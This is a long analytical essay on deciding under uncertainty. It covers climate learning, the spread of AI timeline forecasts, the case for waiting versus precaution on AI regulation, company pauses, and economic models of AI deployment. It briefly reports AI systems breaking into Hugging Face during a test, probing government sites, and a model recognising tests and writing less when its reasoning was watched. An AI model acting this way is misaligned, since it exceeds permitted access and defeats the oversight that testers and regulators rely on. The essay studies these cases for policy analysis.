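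This argument depends on learning soon, and some of the most important facts about the climate have been slow to emerge. Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. The narrower range made the mildest outcomes much less likely, but it took about forty years to reach.

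In the plant example, as with the botanists' survey of the valley, waiting is better only if the answer is likely enough to arrive in time. At the original price of 40, that chance has to be above 1/4 when d is 10 and above 2/3 when d is 30. If each decade of delay adds 10 to d and the answer takes four decades, waiting no longer has an advantage by the time the answer arrives.

Knowing the climate's sensitivity wouldn't settle the matter either, because people would still disagree about how much harm a given amount of warming does. In Webster's model, expected losses depended more on this harm than on climate sensitivity or the ocean. Some information about the harm may come only from the warming itself. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), society learns about damage from experiencing it or from its absence, and the best carbon price grows faster than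 the economy until there has been enough warming to learn from, and more slowly after that. A government that waits for clear evidence of damage may therefore not get it until the damage has happened. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that cutting emissions would also help to show what causes warming.

The argument for waiting until technology gets cheaper depends on why prices fall. If they fall because of research that will happen anyway, waiting is sensible. But some technologies, including solar panels, have become cheaper partly because manufacturers gained experience making them. Suppose building this plant now would reduce the cost of later plants by a total of 30 if warming is severe and the government needs them. Building now is then worth 10 + (1/2 × 30) = 25, and waiting is better only while d is below 10. If every country waits for others to pay for the expensive early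 plants, the price may never fall.

Finally, the damage may be abrupt. A small addition to warming could push an ice sheet past the threshold at which its collapse becomes unavoidable. In the plant example, d has to include the chance of such an event. If a delay adds a 10% chance of an extra loss of 500 when warming is severe, the expected value of d rises by 50, which is enough to make building now the better choice even if the delay does no other harm. Narain and Fisher's model includes a risk of this kind, in which the probability of catastrophe rises with the stock of pollution. If the climate has such thresholds, a model in which damage rises smoothly will make delay look safer than it is.

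A government can also treat some cuts differently from others. Suppose it can choose among many plants that each prevent the same damage as before but have different costs. If d is 20 and the government expects to learn nothing more, it should build every plant that costs less than 50. If it expects to learn how severe warming is, it should now build only those that cost less than 20, because a plant is worth building at once when its cost is below the damage that delay would cause. If warming then proves to be severe, it should build those that cost between 20 and 80. So even a government with good reason to expect an answer soon should make the cheapest cuts now. If it raises d to 40, because learning is slower than it hoped or because it has found a risk of abrupt damage, it should also build the plants that cost between 20 and 40 now.

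## Thin AI forecasts as a reason to wait or to take precautions

People who try to predict what advanced AI will do have a few years of test results and a lot of conflicting expert opinion, while climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records. Some people conclude that governments should hold off on costly AI rules until they know more, while others conclude that governments should take precautions now because they may not know more in time.

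### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting other events. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

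The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has its own tests for general AI.

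| Forecast | Event | Median date | Condition or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | If it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | If it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Forecasts as of July 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Survey from December 2024 |
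| AI Impacts | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Same survey |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Forecast from April 2026 |

The table makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the forecasts are for different events. But the two AI Impacts questions describe nearly the same event, and their answers are 56 years apart. The researchers aren't sure why. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar gap in an earlier round, with medians of 2047 and 2116. Respondents in that round were asked to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

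Who answers a survey also matters. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

A simple model from the AI Futures Project shows how much a forecast can depend on one doubtful number. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, and suppose that u − 1 doubles every d months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20, the time until it arrives is

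d × log₂[19/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2 and d = 5, which put the milestone about 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey, though they may be overestimating. If d stays at 5, the milestone arrives in autumn 2027 with a speedup of 4, and in spring 2030 with a speedup of 1.04.

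### What a change in a forecast says about weight

AI Impacts' median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Comments on a copy of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) indicate that the group moved its dates later during 2025 and then part of the way back. In the update itself, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

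A large change in a forecast after a few months of news suggests the earlier forecast had little weight. But people can also change a forecast without learning anything new about the world. One forecaster in those comments corrected their own dates after thinking harder, and admitted their views weren't very stable. AI Impacts surveys different people each time, so some of the change in its medians may come from who replied.

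A forecast that doesn't change may have little weight too, just as the probability of heads for an untested coin stays at 1/2 as long as nobody tosses it. But a forecast can also gain weight while barely changing. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasts became only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident because they had added two new methods, based on programming speed and company revenue, and both gave dates close to those from their original method.

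That agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had found it. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. As with Turing's decibans, adding up the three results as if they were independent would count some of the evidence twice.

More data may not narrow the forecasts. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily increase it. If progress were slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years.

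Some evidence does arrive quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. This counts against the experts' short-term forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2050, because people disagree about how well progress on software tasks carries over to other work.

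### Probabilities of catastrophe

The evidence about harm is thinner still. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a number.

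Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in an interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Keynes would have seen no contradiction in giving a number while doubting it, since he thought even slight evidence could support a probability.

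Estimates for less extreme disasters are higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and five more than 10% even with practical safeguards. But "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures are not probabilities of extinction.

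### The argument for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list a 2024 essay in which they argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are "too unreliable to inform policy". There are no past cases to count, and nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the odds. The argument for waiting can be set out as follows:

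1. The probabilities of an AI catastrophe rest on too little evidence to justify very costly policies.
2. Strict rules made now may restrict the wrong things and be hard to repeal.
3. Governments will learn more before any catastrophe becomes unavoidable.
4. Better measurement and more resilient institutions would help whichever forecast is right.
5. So governments should pay for measurement and resilience first, and hold off on the strictest rules.

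The second premise has some historical support. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, notes that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in ways that did more good than harm. For example, a rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous.

Resilience means being able to withstand harm whatever its source, for instance by fixing software faults before attackers use them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over restrictions on what companies can release, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. In a critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that they also think drastic measures against superintelligence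 would make things worse if AI proves to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself.

### The argument for precaution

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that don't work. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes. The case for resolving this dilemma by acting early has these premises:

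1. The chance of severe harm is too high to ignore, even though the evidence is thin.
2. Decisive evidence may not arrive until it is too late to prevent the harm.
3. AI companies control much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep going.
4. If governments demand strong proof of danger before they act, thin evidence will favour the companies by default.
5. So governments should take precautions now and relax them if the evidence turns out to be reassuring.

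Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend the third and fourth premises in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics tobacco and oil companies used to delay regulation. They still want policy to rest on evidence, and argue that regulation should first aim to produce it, for instance by making companies document what they build.

Several events of 2026 support the third premise. METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and guessed that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the report relies on company data that outsiders can't see. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who often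 raised the worry that progress would speed up out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

Sometimes even the company developing an AI model doesn't have the evidence. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026. The researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in at the time, and OpenAI and METR could investigate it only afterwards.

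### Where the arguments part

The arguments for waiting and for taking precautions both start from the premise that the evidence is thin. They differ in their assumptions about how fast governments will learn, how easily anyone can undo a mistake and how much harm a delay would do.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous enough to do damage of 500. A strict rule would prevent the damage but costs 5 now and 15 later. Keeping the rule throughout is worth (0.1 × 500) − 20 = 30, compared with never having it. If the government waits, it can prevent the damage only if clear evidence arrives first. Let t be the probability that it does. Waiting is then worth

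0.1 × t × (500 − 15) = 48.5t

So the government should wait only if t is above about 62%. If the chance of danger is 5%, it should wait if t is above about 21%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about unreliable probabilities, since the difference between 5% and 10% can change the decision, and the AI Impacts median went from one to the other in a year. But the government can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a number, because if it waits, it takes the same risk as a government that chose a low one.

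The probability t needed to justify waiting is higher if the government can lift the rule. Suppose it adopts the rule now and drops it if evidence arrives that the system is safe. With a 10% chance of danger, this plan is worth 30 + 13.5t, and waiting is better only if t is above about 86%. If early rules tend to be permanent, as opponents of early regulation fear, the plan loses this advantage over waiting.

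The chance that evidence will arrive in time depends on how suddenly AI could become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Evidence about how fast AI spreads doesn't always help to predict how suddenly it could become dangerous, since businesses may be slow to adopt a system that hackers start using at once.

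People have been badly wrong before about how quickly they would learn more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. By late 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, was writing that an AI had already solved one. Events may settle other disagreements as quickly, but nobody wants a disagreement about catastrophe to be settled by the catastrophe happening.

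Reversibility applies to the AI systems as well as to the rules. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that anyone may download or undo a break-in that has already happened. A chatbot that gives poor advice is easier to correct.

Delay can also harm people. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models for science and medicine while companies stopped building more powerful ones. That reduces the harm from a pause but doesn't remove it, since a future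 model might find cures that today's can't.

*Radical Optionality* takes a position between the two arguments. It recognises that uncertainty tempts governments to delay, and that delay has its own risks. It aims to give governments more ways to respond later. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports this aim with three explicit assumptions: there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, nobody knows what form it will take, and governments will have to oversee it eventually. If these are right, training inspectors now has the same kind of quasi-option value as the zoo's frog colony, because a government can't hire and train them quickly.

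### Reports and tests

Some policies aim to produce evidence while development continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes several for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally, as well as before they sold it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.

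Risk assessments, tests, incident reports and evaluators inside companies would produce evidence at different times. Risk assessments come first but are partly predictions, since nobody can test a model before training it. Tests can be run before release. Incident reports describe what a model did, but only after the incident. Evaluators inside a company could see problems as they develop and check whether its safeguards work as the company claims.

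Tests are useful only if a dangerous model is more likely to fail them than a safe one. Rodriguez reports that Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less.

Suppose a safe model always passes a test, while a dangerous one passes only when it recognises the test. If the chance of danger is 10% beforehand and a dangerous model recognises half of all tests, one pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a dangerous model recognised every test, the chance would stay at 10% however many tests the model passed. According to Rodriguez, Astra's testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More testing doesn't help much if a company treats an unclear result as permission to continue.

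### Commitments to stop

A company can instead promise to stop if it finds a specified danger. This works like a stopping rule, with the advantage that the company sets the threshold for stopping before it knows how much money a particular model would make. The company doesn't have to slow down until a test shows that a model has reached the threshold.

The promise holds only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. One argument for both changes is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one.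 But they make the decision to stop depend on rivals' actions as well as on test results.

In 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it held back its biggest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more tests. In late September it announced a broader pause in training its latest models. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). These pauses show that a company will sometimes delay training in response to evidence, but in both cases OpenAI decided for itself when the evidence was good enough to start again.

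Amodei wants to move part of that decision into law, so that authorities could block the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability level without meeting matching safety standards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that governments should have the power to block models but expects their judgements to be contested, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe.

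### Slowing down before there is proof

Under proposals to pace AI development, companies would slow down without first finding that a model is dangerous. In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

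Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would extend its delay in pretraining its next model if it judged in January that its safety and security improvements were insufficient. The delay therefore has option value, because what the company learns could change what it does next.

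Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that period, it won't use the model to improve the next generation, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days and allow a qualified agency to extend it. Researchers could then study each model before developers use it to build its successor.

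Lifland, who works on the AI Futures forecasts, has estimated how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. They also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. A six-week delay that postpones them by only a few days could still give safety researchers six weeks to find a fault, provided they have tests that can find it.

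Pacing AI development also requires a way to measure its speed. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text during pretraining and proposed them as a measure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that outsiders can't observe how fast AI is improving itself. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators with access to the companies could help domestically, but an international agreement would work only if China and the United States each let them in.

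Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement, and to hold off on AI that could threaten human survival until they know with high confidence how to make it safe. He would let development resume slowly if the talks failed and China was determined to race ahead. If a delay ended with no clear evidence either way, Anthropic could continue under Amodei's standard, while Lifland's would keep the pause in place as long as an agreement was possible.

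## Economic models of when to deploy AI while its risks are uncertain

Since 2023, economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt AI that may prove harmful. In most of them, a single planner chooses for everyone and tries to maximize expected benefit minus expected harm. The planner can deploy the technology everywhere at once, introduce it gradually, or pause.

### A two-period example

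A two-period example is enough to show why the models lead to different advice. Let b be the benefit of using AI for one period, d the harm it does in that period if it is harmful, and μ the probability that it is harmful. Let λ be the chance that waiting one period would reveal the harm, if there is any, and r the share of use that society can stop once it knows of the harm.

Suppose b is 10, d is 40 and μ is 0.3, and the planner can stop all use in the second period, so r is 1. Using AI in the first period has an expected value of 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2. If the planner knows the truth by the second period, they will use AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The whole plan then has one of these values:

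| | Only use reveals harm | Time alone reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one period | 0 | 7 |

If people can discover the harm only by using AI, a planner who waits will learn nothing by the second period, and so will never deploy. The planner should deploy now and accept an expected loss at first. If the harm will come to light whether or not anyone uses AI, the planner should wait, even though the benefit, the harm and the probability are the same in both cases.

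Many real cases lie in between. Suppose use is certain to reveal any harm, while waiting reveals it with probability λ. Each plan loses 9 in expectation if AI runs in the second period despite being harmful, since 0.3 × (40 − 10) = 9. So the plans are worth:

Deploy now: 7 − 2 − 9(1 − r) = 9r − 4

Wait: 7 − 9(1 − λ) = 9λ − 2, or 0 if that is negative

If all use is reversible, waiting is better only if λ is above 7/9, or about 78%. If waiting reveals nothing, deploying now is better only if society can reverse more than 4/9 of the use.

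### Why a better technology can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time reveals the harm. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which means that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, so every year without one makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe:

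dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If the disaster arrives, each sector using the new technology has a chance of 1 − r of being unable to switch back. A sector should therefore adopt it when

extra output this year > μλ(1 − r) × what the sector would lose by being stuck

As μ falls and the technology improves, more sectors meet this condition, starting with those where misuse would do the least harm. The planner gains no evidence by adopting early, because in this model the number of users doesn't affect how soon the harm appears. Adopting slowly only reduces the number of sectors that are stuck with the technology if the harm appears.

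In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly harm is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The planner should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

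The planner should be more cautious with the faster technology partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. At their discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that starts at 1 and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, if growth is 2.6% a year, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038) = 500 if it is 3.8%. A few years of forgone extra output are small compared with a loss of that size. By their formula, the planner should start using the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but only in the safest sectors, and should wait longer to use it in the dangerous ones.

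This result depends on the harm being larger than the output. If it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the harm. A government can slow them down with a tax, but a tax at the same rate in every sector can't change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media company might be among the first to use AI that spreads disinformation because it's profitable, even if the harm to democracy is severe. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

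### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone reveals harm, which he calls "lab learning". Some harms depend on how people respond to AI. For example, a laboratory test may not show whether students who use a chatbot will lose their motivation or find new ways to learn.

In his model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of people using AI, so the prospect of learning is a reason to deploy sooner if society can reverse adoption. In the two-period example, a planner who will learn nothing should deploy only if μ is below 25%, while one who will learn from use should deploy if μ is below 40%.

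If adoption is irreversible, learning from use can favour either more or less of it. Suppose nobody can stop using AI once they start, and the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use AI in the first period. If no harm appears, the planner extends it to everyone. The other numbers are as before:

| Probability of harm | Deploy everywhere at once | Best partial start |
|---|---|---|
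| 20% | 4 | 4.7, with 67% of people |
| 26% | −0.8 | 1.4, with 47% of people |
| 30% | −4 | Never worth starting |

At 20%, a planner who would otherwise deploy everywhere should hold back, while at 26%, one who would otherwise never deploy should run a large trial. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and respond to. His argument for deploying early doesn't apply to a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to use the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn, but add that it may also increase the risk.

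Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer knows, by setting an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. In the 26% case above, a simple version would cap use at 47% in the first period, then either freeze it there or lift the cap.

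A speed limit works because the developer in this model gains at least as much as society from taking risks. If the developer still chooses to go slower than the limit, it has found a good reason for restraint, and society benefits too. The regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and it still has to set the limit using its own probabilities.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

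Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and causes extinction with a fixed probability each year. The planner should keep using it until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the planner should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

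How long the planner should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures by relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the planner should use AI for 40 years. Over that time consumption rises 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and the planner should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side is only 5, and the planner shouldn't use AI at all.

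In a second version, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they directly offset the risk of death.

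Jones treats the risk as known and says that his yearly figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The first version of his model can show how much it would help to know which figure is right. If γ is 1 and the two figures are equally likely, a planner who can't find out which is right should use AI for about 7.5 years. A planner who can find out should use it for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. By the model's measure of welfare, a planner who doesn't know the risk should accept up to a 5% chance of immediate extinction to find out.

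The model also leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had caused the analysis to miss the best solutions, and some pauses were worthwhile after all. Another objection is that Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could justify more caution.

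### How long to delay superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if AI far more capable than humans cured ageing. Launching such AI now would therefore raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

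That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research is reducing the risk, waiting may be better still, though some people will die in the meantime. Suppose the risk falls at a constant rate k, and let m be the current death rate of 1/40 a year. The planner should launch when the risk has fallen to

m × (1 − 40/1,400) / (m + k)

If the risk starts at 50%, this simple version gives the following delays:

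| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |

Bostrom likewise finds that waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and that a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. The best delay is usually less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

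The best delay is much longer if ordinary medicine improves or if future generations count. At 10% progress, it would rise from 9.4 years to about 15 if people could expect to live another 80 years without superintelligence. It would rise to about 38 years if the planner cared only about humanity's survival and faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes that a successful launch would remove.

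In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, "abhorrent". In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. His paper therefore shows what follows from considering only existing people, and isn't his overall recommendation.

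### The price of a pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how much AI users would lose from a pause. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project expects this period to last 18 months at full speed, and puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI in that time at 75%.

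A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each stage of development by no more than 12 months. Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. Gan's central estimate is that each halving would take 2.9 months if they can use all the company's computing power, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan estimates.

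In the policy Gan studies most closely, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule but from a later start. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a one-year pause it can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest to continue safety research or serve customers.

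If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to meet both guarantees, one version of the policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the regulator knew that the central estimate was right, a pause of 7.5 months could be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable in this model, because a regulator without it has to impose a longer pause to give the same guarantee.

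### Doubtful inputs and competing developers

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer from a survey of AI researchers. With the original 10%, the planner in their slower-growth case should finish adopting AI about 11 years earlier.

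The rate of learning is just as uncertain. In the two-period example, a planner who could reverse all use should wait only if a period of testing has at least a 78% chance of revealing the harm. Testers can't assume a chance that high for AI models that recognise tests and behave differently during them. The planner also needs to know how much use society could stop. An economic model can show which of these numbers would change the decision, but the numbers have to come from outside the model.

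No single planner decides how fast to develop AI. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision "a big if". Suppose that in the two-period example, time alone would reveal the harm, so society should wait. A company that gets all the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm expects to gain 10 − (0.3 × 10) = 7 in the first period, so it will deploy at once.

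Competition can also make it better to deploy now, even for a company that bears all the harm it causes, just as a possible rival made it better to build the widget factory at once. Waiting is worth 7 to this company and deploying now is worth 5, so it should deploy now if its chance of losing the market by waiting is above 2/7, or about 29%. Two companies that fear losing the market to each other may both deploy now, even though each would prefer that both wait.

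Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that people who value only their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity. Safer methods may then fail to reduce the overall danger, because such people can respond by launching sooner. Gan's model represents competition only by the 12-month deadline and omits the rival's choices. The regulator could allow a longer pause if the rival also slowed down, but even 12 months might be too long if the rival sped up in response.
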